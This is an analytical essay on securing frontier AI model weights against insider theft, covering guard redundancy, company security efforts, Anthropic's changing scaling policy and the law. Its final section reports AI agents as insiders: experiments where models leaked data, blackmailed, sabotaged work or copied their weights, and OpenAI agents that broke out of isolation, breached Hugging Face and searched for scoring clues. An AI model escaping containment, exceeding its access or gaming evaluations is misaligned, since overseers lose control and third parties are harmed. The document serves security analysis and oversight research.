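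One reason is that an extra safeguard can cause the others to fail. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, retells Sagan's example of an aircraft with several engines. A spare engine keeps the aircraft flying if another stops, but it also adds a chance of a fire that brings the whole aircraft down. Similarly, each extra guard adds a chance that one of the guards works for the attackers. In one database that Bunn and Sagan cite, guards committed 41% of the insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities.

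Sagan had described an accident of this kind in an earlier book, and the Arms Control Wonk blog post *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2009) summarises the case. The US Air Force kept a B-52 bomber circling over its early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, so that if the station stopped reporting, the crew could say whether an attack had destroyed it or only communications had failed. The bomber crashed about seven miles from the station. If it had hit the radar, the United States might have thought a nuclear attack had begun.

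Sagan's next reason is that people make less effort when they expect others to do the job. Norman mentions NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down, even though more than 100 people had reviewed it. He suspects that having so many reviewers contributed to the mistake, but it may just have been hard to see.

The same thing could happen when colleagues approve requests for access to the weights. Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 90% of bad requests. Two reviewers do better only if each still catches more than about 68%. If each relies on the other and catches only 60%, together they catch 84% (1 − 0.4²), which is less than the reviewer working alone.

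Finally, people who feel protected may take more risks. A researcher might leave an extra copy of the weights on a server because he trusts the output limit to keep it there.

### How far Sagan's argument goes

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that these effects are possible but that nobody has published data on how strong they are. He showed how much the result depends on Sagan's assumptions about shirking. In Sagan's example, a single guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn also tried taking off 15% or 5% of whatever effectiveness each guard had left. If the force fails only when every guard fails, independently of the others, the chances of stopping an attack are:

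| Guards | Each loses 15 points per added guard | Each loses 15% of what is left | Each loses 5% of what is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

In Sagan's version of the formula, adding a sixth guard is disastrous, but with a small change to the formula it makes almost no difference. Bunn found the milder versions more plausible because many sites around the world use large guard forces, and the people who run those sites evidently don't believe that guards become useless once there are six of them.

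Larger forces also have advantages that Sagan's example leaves out. With more people, a site can require two guards to be present wherever one guard alone could cause a catastrophe. One traitor is a serious problem among five guards facing three attackers, but probably not among 20. Guards who expect to win are also more likely to stay and fight.

Bunn also warned that when many sites rush to hire guards at once, they may shorten background checks, lower their standards and cut training, which makes it easier for an attacker to get a job as a guard. He cited some evidence, from interviews with guards and other sources, that hurried hiring and overtired guards had weakened security at some American nuclear power plants after 2001. An AI company that doubles its security team in a few months would run a similar risk.

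Ghaffarzadegan built a computer simulation to test Sagan's three reasons. Security rose as managers hired more guards, then fell as more infiltrators got in. Shirking made this worse, but overconfidence alone didn't cause extra guards to reduce security. Security fell because Ghaffarzadegan assumed that the organisation's capacity to supervise guards stays fixed as their number grows. The simulation therefore supports adding supervisors along with guards more than it supports having fewer guards.

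Sagan's argument is strongest where each new person gets the power to do great harm alone. An extra administrator who can read the weights adds much more insider risk than an extra guard who can only search bags. A company can also measure shirking by sending harmless, rule-breaking test requests to one, two or three approvers and counting how many each group catches. Bunn recommended using mock attacks at nuclear sites to collect similar data.

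### Who pays for the delay

Even when a company knows how to resolve these conflicts, it has a weak incentive to do so. If it delays a model by two months to rebuild its servers, it alone loses sales and some of its lead over competitors. But if the rebuild keeps the weights from reaching a hostile state, much of the benefit goes to the public. This is a version of the free-riding problem among teams, but between companies.

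It is also hard to see when a control has worked. Suppose a control delays every release by a month and cuts the chance of theft from 10% to 5% a year. On average it prevents one theft every 20 years. Managers notice the delay at every release, but nobody can tell in which year the control prevented a theft. Bunn makes a similar point about nuclear guards, who have to fight complacency because they protect against events that almost never happen.

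Gladstone AI, a firm that advises American federal agencies, gave The Washington Times (2024) an example of this complacency. An insider at a leading AI company had told the firm about a security official who wasn't worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled the company's own. But a state that had stolen a model would have little reason to publish it. The story is second-hand and Gladstone didn't name the company, so we can't judge from it how common such reasoning was.

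Some people in the industry also argue that slowing down for security work would let China catch up. Edouard Harris, Gladstone's head of technology, called this an illusion, because American developments were "being stolen on a routine basis". If so, a company that neglects security to move faster is also speeding up its competitors. However, Harris gave no examples, and no theft of frontier weights from a leading American company has become public. Whether the security work is worth the delay also depends on how long the delay is and how much the work reduces the chance of theft.

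### Warnings from staff at OpenAI

A Reuters story published by NDTV in November 2026 describes this pressure at OpenAI. According to five people familiar with the matter, some employees were raising security concerns even before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. They took these concerns to senior leaders and the board, and some came away believing that management cared more about keeping up with competitors such as Google and Anthropic.

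They complained mostly about how easily information moved around the company. Most of its code was in one repository, so anyone with access could read the details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have discouraged thieves, but AI agents can now search it. OpenAI also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. Three people said that employees often modified internal tools, including the isolated environments for testing models, and that the changes were not always checked for security problems.

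In 2023 an outsider hacked into OpenAI and took details about GPT-4. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher there, wrote a memo about the danger of Chinese infiltration, called "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", and shared it with some board members. OpenAI said the hacker had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. That is somewhat reassuring about the weights, but it also shows how much an outsider could learn from channels that every employee could read.

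OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security against insiders, criminals and states. It said that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that it now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools. Some of the complaints may describe problems it has since fixed. The sources are anonymous, and outsiders can't check either account.

Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even when they face America's most capable adversaries. He thinks competition forces companies to put speed first, but in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their work for the sake of security, which partly contradicts him.

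Companies also have a better reason than haste for keeping information open. According to NDTV, OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to preserve the open discussion common in academic research because it attracts staff and helps them make discoveries. A company that divides its researchers into sealed groups may lose some of its best people to one that doesn't. This is a much weaker argument for giving many people copies of the weights, since researchers can discuss ideas without them.

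### Moving engineers to security

In August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive at OpenAI, reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. That month, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its work on safeguards had become more urgent because its agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face and its unreleased Astra model showed signs of very strong hacking ability. After Reuters asked about the employees' concerns, OpenAI announced that it was planning its "next internal security sprint".

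Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported the move alongside the company's response to incidents in July, when it disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems during outside tests. But the security effort had begun in early April, and by early summer most teams had met the conditions for returning to their normal work. The effort was therefore mainly a response to the growing abilities of Claude Mythos Preview and to Anthropic's heavy use of AI agents.

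Because of this work, some Anthropic researchers also left model training for a while to focus on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Anthropic says that, as a result, fewer people and automated accounts now have standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. Its computing clusters block all outgoing traffic by default, and internal services must verify each other's identity. It also shut down old infrastructure and improved its monitoring of individual machines.

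These changes, especially the cut in standing access, directly address insider risk. But Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts had access before or after, so outsiders can't tell how large the cut was.

Anthropic acknowledges that the effort also overlooked evaluations, particularly those run by outside testers. In the incidents it disclosed in July, a tester had left an internet connection open by mistake, and Anthropic had relied largely on that one setting to contain the model. Anthropic says its internal security didn't contribute to the incidents, but a company can spend months securing its own network and still depend on a supplier's configuration.

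In late October, Cathedral Systems, a security start-up, said it had hacked into Anthropic and reached Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive model details. Anthropic said the data accessed included some business contact information and basic user account records. Neither company mentioned weights in its statement. The break-in shows that gaps remained after months of extra security work, but not that the work failed, since Anthropic might have lost more without it.

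Temporary staff transfers can clear a backlog. A one-month effort to remove access will reduce the number of accounts that have it, but new projects soon bring new requests. Whether the gains last depends on how many people stay to maintain the controls, and neither company has published that number.

### What to do first

RAND's planning estimate for introducing 262 controls is six to 12 months. Even at that pace, a company would have to finish between five and ten a week, so the order in which it introduces them matters.

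RAND's advice to get one level working well before investing in the next rests mainly on expert judgement. It also has a practical basis, since some controls depend on others. For example, a company can't limit what leaves the servers that hold the weights until it has found the stray copies and moved them onto those servers. Nobody seems to have compared companies that followed this order with companies that didn't.

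The rule has a serious weakness for insider risk, because a company that finishes SL2 first may spend months on measures that aren't meant to stop insiders. The company could start removing unnecessary access immediately, even though that is an SL3 measure, because it requires little new equipment.

The long projects that Thiergart and colleagues put first in their SL5 draft also have to start early. Suppose a secure data centre takes three years and the other controls take one. A company that builds the data centre last will need four years, but one that starts both at once will need three. The case for starting early rests on this kind of planning, and no AI company has yet shown that it works for SL5. The main risk of starting early is that chips or training methods change and the finished building no longer suits them.

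A company could also look for a smaller set of controls that gives most of the benefit. *Cost-Benefit Approach to Optimizing Security Precaution Adoption* argues that enforcing every control through detailed audits may waste scarce staff time. It uses rankings from six cybersecurity experts, based on benefit and cost, to choose which controls to keep. Six opinions are weak evidence, and such rankings may also miss how controls work together. For example, a cheap control may have little value on its own but be the only backup for an important one.

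Shrinking the attack surface avoids some of these choices, because a company doesn't have to patch, monitor or guard a system it has switched off. RAND makes this the main theme of SL3. It quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who said that against a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability", and that finding a particular bug is a detail. If each of a company's internal services has 20 security settings, closing ten services removes 200 settings that someone could get wrong.

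When Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April 2026, it found problems in more than 10% of those in use and removed them until staff had fixed them. It also traced some faults to messy code that had accumulated. This clean-up of training tasks didn't measure protection against theft, but it suggests that when a system grows fast, faults build up that nobody has time to find while it is still changing.

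At SL3, RAND also wants companies to enforce security rules in code rather than rely on employees to remember them. For example, a server can refuse all outgoing connections except those on a short list. This helps because tired or hurried people break rules they could follow, as with Norman's propped-open doors. But again, there is no public measurement of how much it lowers the chance of theft, and people will still look for ways around a rule that blocks legitimate work.

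Enforcing a rule in code also replaces many small human errors with the risk of one large one. If 1,000 employees each have to remember a rule, a few will forget on any given day, but a mistake in a program that enforces it can expose every server at once. So can a dishonest administrator who changes the program. The company can reduce this danger by trying each change on a few servers first and requiring approval from someone outside the team that wrote it. These steps slow down urgent repairs, so the company also has to decide in advance who may skip them and review each exception afterwards.

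## What have companies promised, and what does the law demand?

AI companies write most of their own rules for protecting model weights. After a 2024 AI summit in Seoul, twelve companies published safety frameworks, which are policies for keeping their models from causing a catastrophe. A typical framework names a dangerous ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and describes the safeguards the company will use once a model has that ability. Protecting the weights from theft is one such safeguard.

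Most frameworks are too vague for an outsider to predict what a company will do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

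The scores are low partly because most of the companies attach phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" to important decisions like pausing development. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. A company can hardly break a promise of "appropriate" security for its weights, and nobody can tell from that promise whether a dishonest researcher could copy them.

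Several companies also judge their risk by comparison with competitors. Stelling and colleagues warn that this could let standards fall across the industry. This dynamic resembles Varian's weakest-link problem, in which no team has a reason to do more than the team that does least.

OpenAI has made an unusual promise about models that customers can't use yet. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, OpenAI requires extra safety and security controls during development for any model that has reached, or that OpenAI expects to reach, a "Critical" ability in one of the areas it tracks. The rule applies whether or not OpenAI releases the model. This matters for insider risk because staff can use a new model long before customers can. But the commentary describes the details of these controls, and of how and when OpenAI would apply them, as vague or missing.

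The promise also depends on OpenAI testing the model. Companies make many internal versions for research, some without the usual safeguards, and may never test them against the threshold. A thief might prefer a version without those safeguards, because it wouldn't need fine-tuning to remove refusals.

Anthropic has published much more about who should be unable to steal its weights. This has let outsiders examine its promises closely, and they have found a large exception for insiders.

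### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 is a different standard from RAND's similarly named SL3.

One trigger for ASL-3 was a model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to use them. Anthropic then had to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". These attackers included criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, Anthropic's own employees and state hackers who use broad, untargeted methods. Anthropic excluded states that specifically target it, along with about ten other groups with similar resources,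 because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not greatly increase the harm they could do.

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote about insiders in its policy. The old footnote excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to Anthropic's record of the policy's versions. The new one excluded all insiders working for a state and all "sophisticated" insiders.

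Anthropic counts an insider as "sophisticated" if they have continuous access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The label is misleading because it depends only on access. A junior engineer who can request an hour's access is sophisticated even if he knows nothing about hacking. Insiders without such access are "basic", however skilled they are. The standard still covered basic insiders but no longer covered sophisticated ones, who are best placed to copy the weights.

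Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 as its first model under ASL-3 protection. The company had not established that the model needed this protection but could not rule it out.

### The reasons for the change

Anthropic explains the change in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The weapons risk it was guarding against involves large numbers of people using a model without working safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests that reliably gets past a model's safeguards) was more likely to lead to this than theft. It also thought the relatively small number of employees who could steal a model did not significantly affect the risk.

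ASL-3 also covered models that could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic's main worry was that such a model might sabotage the company from inside, which could happen without anyone stealing it.

These reasons have some force. A jailbreak posted on a forum can spread in an afternoon, and anyone with an ordinary account can try it. But a single theft can also give large numbers of people an unguarded model. When LLaMA leaked, it apparently took only one person with the file to put it online. An insider who sold the weights to a single buyer would be less likely to spread them so widely, though the buyer might resell them or lose control of them too.

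Anthropic did not say how many employees the exclusion covered, although its argument depends on the number being small. Critics suspected it might cover a large share of the technical staff, since many researchers need to work with the weights in some way.

They also pointed out that outside criminals often get in by taking over an employee's account. The standard still required Anthropic to stop organised criminals, but not the employees whose accounts those criminals would most want. Anthropic requires a second person to approve each request for the weights, which helps against both groups.

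Anthropic could also keep protecting its models under ASL-3 until one crossed the next threshold, so the same exclusion might apply to models much more capable than Claude Opus 4. A stolen model that could do junior research work would be valuable to a rival laboratory, whether or not it sabotaged anything.

The timing led critics to wonder whether Anthropic had relaxed the standard because it could not meet it. That may be so, but Anthropic might also have met the old standard through burdensome temporary measures that it did not want to continue. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right. Anthropic did at least record and explain the change. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments in the frameworks had weakened without clear justification, and that without a change log it is hard to tell a sensible correction from a retreat.

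Although the standard excluded these insiders, Anthropic had published plans in October 2024 to protect against them. The plans included a structured insider threat programme, several clearance levels for staff, and research tools that give no direct access to the weights. Anthropic also planned to have testers simulate insider attacks, to plant fake weights as decoys and to sweep its offices for listening devices. These plans were non-binding, so nobody can hold the company to them.

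### Are a cloud provider's staff insiders?

A dispute in November 2025 showed how much the exclusion depended on the meaning of one word. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in Habryka (2025), *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, that Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, yet ran Claude in many ordinary data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He argued that if a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, its staff could get to the machines and probably extract the weights.

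Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions. Anthropic had earlier said that outside partners must have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders. According to Habryka, Clinton later briefly added that the May change dealt with the concern.

Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, said more explicitly that the threat was outside the policy's scope because people at a cloud provider who have authorised access count as insiders. He also doubted that these companies had teams whose job was to steal from their partners, or that executives would approve such a theft at the current level of AI.

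Habryka had understood "sophisticated insiders" to mean perhaps 50 to 100 people at Anthropic, but he thought Karnofsky's reading might expand the group to 2,000 to 3,000. If each person has an independent 0.1% chance of being malicious, the chance that at least one is malicious is about 10% for 100 people and 86% for 2,000. Karnofsky disputed the larger number and said that the outsiders covered by the definition would be fewer than the people inside Anthropic. They differed partly because Karnofsky meant people with permission to use the weights, while Habryka meant everyone who could physically or digitally reach a machine that processes them.

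Karnofsky's definition of an insider is better for analysing risk, because a cloud provider's technicians may also be able to reach the weights. But when a company excludes insiders from the threats it promises to guard against, a broad definition weakens the promise. Anthropic could have avoided this by listing the groups it excluded.

Habryka guessed there was about a 6% chance that Amazon, Google or Microsoft would think it worth trying to steal a competitor's weights within a year. Neither he nor Karnofsky had data on this. Habryka thought Anthropic's choice did not match what the company had written, but he didn't think it was especially reckless.

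Karnofsky instead concluded from the argument that such a specific policy was probably a mistake, because nobody can know in advance which measures will reduce risk the most. Three months later, Anthropic replaced the policy with a less specific one.

### From commitments to recommendations

Under its old policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separated what the company plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It therefore says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

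The table compares the two versions from 2025 with version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026.

| Version | Ability that triggers protection | Attackers to stop | Insiders to stop | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 (March 2025) | Helping people with basic training to make weapons of mass destruction | Criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, untargeted state hacking | All except highly sophisticated ones working for a state | To meet the standard |
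| 2.2 (May 2025) | The same | The same | Only those without access to systems that process weights | To meet the standard |
| 3.4 | The same, for chemical and biological weapons | Individuals and small teams | No separate rule | To keep or improve its ASL-3 protections |
| 3.4 | Replacing the rare experts needed for new chemical or biological weapons | Well-resourced groups | No separate rule | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for more kinds of misuse |
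| 3.4 | Automating AI research | Everyone up to leading states | All, including the chief executive | Security research and close monitoring of its own AI development |

The attackers for the last two abilities come from Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations, and its own promise is weaker. For both abilities, it recommends security roughly at RAND's SL4. This is a little odd when the attackers are leading states, since RAND designed SL4 to stop those states' standard operations but not their top-priority ones.

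The recommendation for automated AI research is the strictest rule on insiders in any version of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic thinks even malicious employees "with maximal levels of access" should get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. This would require strong controls on everyone, including the chief executive and the most privileged engineers. For example, a two-person rule would have to work even when one person is the other's boss.

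Anthropic's own plan for that stage is instead to keep records of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, both human and AI. It also plans ambitious research into protection against the best-resourced attackers. Better records would help to catch a thief and might deter one, but they can't stop a theft unless the system raises the alarm while it is happening.

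The strict recommendation on malicious insiders also applies late, and a model could be very valuable to a thief before then. Anthropic counts AI research as automated if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has doubled the pace of progress. The July 2026 revision clarified that a steady or slowing pace does not count, even if progress would be much slower without AI.

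Until then, Anthropic relies on the protections it built for ASL-3. The company says it will maintain or improve them and publish any changes. But it designed them for a standard that excluded from its scope anyone who could request access to systems that process the weights, and version 3.4 does not reverse that exclusion.

Some commitments depend on what competitors do. Anthropic has promised that if it has clear evidence that only it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that the risk is contained, unless it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that stage have contained the risk, it will match or exceed their precautions. Such evidence may be hard to get for weight security, because companies have good reason to keep the details secret. Anthropic, for example, has not published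 its limit on outgoing data.

### Who checks

Companies in other dangerous industries use independent oversight to stop commercial pressure from overriding safety. Stelling and colleagues looked for the same practices in twelve AI companies' frameworks and found few. The median score for having a senior executive responsible for risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Governance showed the largest gap between the best existing practice, at 75%, and the median, at 20%, possibly because these practices don't depend on new AI research.

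Anthropic scored 75% for its "responsible scaling officer", who oversees the policy. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report on the dangers of its models and the protections in place. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer decide whether the assessment is adequate, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are just as risky, the board and the trust must also approve the report. The chief executive's role in this process is awkward for insider risk, because the same policy recommends controls that could stop a malicious chief executive.

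Anthropic must get an outside review only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out important information. Since April 2026, the trust can also request a review at any time. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see nearly everything and can publish their disagreements. Anthropic also has a third party check about once a year whether it has followed its main procedures. That reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published its reports on time without finding out whether a researcher can copy the weights.

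Employees are another check, but giving them more information creates a risk. Until July 2026, Anthropic had to share the complete Risk Report with all staff who had regular clearance. Some of the contents are too sensitive to circulate widely in a growing company, so it now has to share the complete version with at least 200 employees, and everyone else with regular clearance gets a version with minimal omissions. The change reduces what a disloyal employee could learn, but leaves fewer people able to notice if the public version hides something important.

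Anthropic staff who think the company has broken the policy can report it anonymously to a choice of recipients. If the complaint is about the responsible scaling officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to protect staff who report from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. The promise about public concerns is broader than RAND's SL4 advice on reporting outside the company, which covers only suspected improper access to the weights. But the internal process covers only breaches of the policy, so staff can't use it to report that the company ignored a recommendation it never promised to follow.

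### What the law adds

The law has begun to turn some voluntary frameworks into obligations. The European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. According to Stelling and colleagues, signatories must give the EU's AI Office a risk management framework that meets specified criteria. The code, as published in 2025, also calls for companies to name the attackers their security should stop, including insiders.

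California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, which must also cover models they use only internally. The framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer or modification by internal or external parties. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

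The maximum fine depends on how violations are counted. Suppose a company promises to run RAND's 262 controls for SL3 and an inspector finds 50 of them switched off. The maximum fine is $50 million if each one is a separate violation, but $1 million if the whole lapse is a single violation. The smaller fine is 0.5% of the cost of a model that took $200 million to develop, and would not persuade many companies to delay a release.

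A penalty for breaking one's own promises also rewards companies for promising little. Varian proposed that only those who fall below a standard of care should pay for a failure, but he meant a standard that applied to everyone. Under the California law, a company that commits to a list of specific controls can break its framework in many more ways than one that promises only "appropriate" measures. The EU's criteria leave less room for vague promises, though much depends on how strictly officials apply them.

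Anthropic says its scaling policy may meet some legal requirements, but that it uses separate documents where the law differs or goes further. A breach of the scaling policy might therefore have no legal consequences, and anyone who wants to know what Anthropic owes the public under California law has to read the company's legal framework as well.

A law could instead require every frontier developer to stop a particular class of attacker, including insiders with access to the weights. Companies' promises would then be comparable, and companies would no longer benefit from keeping them vague. But regulators would need inspectors able to judge whether a company had succeeded, and a fixed list of controls could soon be out of date. Stelling and colleagues note that older industries improved their safety rules gradually by learning from accidents. Regulators can't rely on that approach for weights,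 because the first serious accident may be a theft that can't be undone.

### How secure are the companies in practice?

Public estimates put leading AI companies at or near RAND's SL3. In May 2025, Thiergart thought most were just finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3. She said a few might have begun on SL4, while some were much lower. She called this her own estimate and noted that no company states its level publicly. She works with people across the industry, so she probably knows more than most outsiders, but she did not describe inspecting any of the companies.

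About a year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put frontier companies broadly at SL3, again without giving a source. The difference between the two estimates might reflect progress over the year or two people's different impressions of the same level of security.

The commentary's other evidence is mixed. It credits Anthropic with some measures close to SL4, such as letting only approved programs run on company devices. Anthropic's limits on outgoing data were also a step towards SL4, but the company enforced them in the network and SL4 requires hardware enforcement. In March 2026, however, a badly configured publishing system revealed information about Claude Mythos Preview earlier than Anthropic intended, and later that month the company accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. These mistakes do not show that the weights were exposed, but they do show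 that careless insiders could still release confidential material at one of the companies that had published most about its security.

"Roughly SL3" probably overstates protection against insiders. SL3 should stop an employee with access to the weights from stealing them, but in May 2025 Anthropic decided that its own standard did not need to cover that threat. The company may have done more than its standard required, but it seems more likely that people who estimate a company's level think mainly about outside hackers, and that protection against insiders is weaker.

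Stelling and colleagues provide the most systematic evidence, scoring 780 combinations of company and criterion, but they assessed only documents. They acknowledge that companies may not do what they have written, and that they scored whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was. Anthropic scored highest, but its score dates from December 2025, before it rewrote its policy.

Inspections do take place, but the public learns little from them. Anthropic said in 2025 that outside auditors had examined its initial design for ASL-3 and suggested important improvements. An audit of a design can find a missing control, but it can't show whether staff follow the rules every day. Anthropic also holds several security certifications that required audits, including ISO 27001, a general standard for managing information security. These certifications, which customers of any software company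 might ask for, don't establish whether a researcher could take the weights.

Another of Anthropic's measures, the share of its employees working in security, is easy to check but even less informative. Anthropic had expected to need 5% to 10%, and in May 2025 it reported 5.2%, including people in "security-adjacent" roles. A company could reach that figure without anyone working on insider risk.

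Companies' admissions about their own security gaps may be the most useful evidence on insider risk. Anthropic published its latest Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July. According to the blog ai.rud.is (2026), Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring still did not cover all employees or all activity on sensitive computing clusters. A company has little reason to invent a weakness like this, so the admission is more believable than a claim of success. Outsiders still can't tell from it how large the gap was, or whether anyone could have copied the weights while unmonitored.

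A company could answer that by publishing the results of staged thefts that start from an ordinary researcher's account. It could keep the method secret and still say how long the testers had and how many layers of security they got through.

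## Do AI agents working inside a company add a new kind of insider?

AI companies now give accounts to AI agents as well as researchers. Agents are models connected to software that lets them act, for example by editing files, running commands or starting experiments. They need passwords or keys to do this, just as employees do. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude writes over 80% of the company's internal code. OpenAI said that in six months it had increased the share of computing power it spends on writing internal AI code a hundredfold.

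Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that internal models, and the employees who use them, often have access to training infrastructure, security controls and model weights. The usual definition of an insider covers only people, so an agent with the same access as an engineer falls outside it.

### Apollo Research's argument

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, wants to close that gap. Its June 2026 memo, *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), starts from American government definitions, in which an insider has authorised access and does something with it that causes harm. The harm can come about "wittingly or unwittingly", so an insider needn't intend it.

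Their first premise is that AI models now have authorised access. The memo is about government, and its evidence includes models on classified military networks and a Pentagon AI service with more than 1.3 million users. What Delaney and colleagues describe makes the premise at least as easy to accept for AI companies.

The second premise is that a model can act against the organisation that uses it. Researchers call a model misaligned when its goals, and therefore its actions, differ from what its developers or users intended. In experiments, models have leaked information, attempted blackmail, sabotaged work and tried to copy their own weights. Some have also lied about what they did or secretly obtained access to restricted tools. Models also make mistakes, which count if the definition includes unwitting harm.

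Pistillo and colleagues conclude that the risk from such a model is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk a human insider poses. The risk from models might even be higher, since most official rules refer to "a person" or "personnel" and existing insider threat programmes may therefore not cover models at all.

The second premise is weaker, because most of the evidence comes from experiments designed to provoke bad behaviour. The memo acknowledges that models won't necessarily behave this way in real use. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) comes closer to everyday conditions. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It concluded that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without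 human knowledge or permission. But they lacked the means to make one that could withstand serious efforts to find and stop it. The published findings may be more favourable than the full ones, because the companies could redact information or silently withdraw from the exercise, and METR says it left out some unflattering claims.

Even if both premises hold, they show only that a model and a person can do the same harm, not that the same defences will work against both. A faulty backup program also has authorised access and can leak files by accident, yet nobody would use an insider threat programme to guard against that. Unlike the backup program, an agent can look for another route when something blocks it.

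### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, its agents broke into the model-sharing website Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents ran on isolated virtual computers and were meant to work separately, without internet access. They found flaws in an internal service that all of them could reach, used it to exchange messages, and got onto the internet, from which they reached Hugging Face. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

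Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks. They had found a way to produce the required answers anyway, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they had got those answers. They apparently went into Hugging Face's systems mainly to look for clues about the scoring. OpenAI says its program made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

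This was not a theft of weights, and neither company has reported losing any. *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face* (Shivam) reports that Hugging Face found the only customer content the agents accessed was the test solutions in five datasets. The agents also downloaded four private code repositories, according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026). But in the following week, agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, which would be very useful to someone trying to steal weights.

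The containment failed more than once and, as with human insiders, a warning sign didn't reach the people who needed it. In late May a team at OpenAI noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the managers who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI had rebuilt the shared service by 8 July, but agents were back on the internet the same day. The alert that exposed the full problem came on 19 July, eight days after the main attack on Hugging Face began.

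OpenAI already had software that reads its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company says the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI improved the software using what it learned from this incident, so it may do less well against something new.

The restriction between agents and the restriction on internet access both failed through the same shared service, so they were never independent layers. OpenAI's technical report lists independence between controls among its main security lessons.

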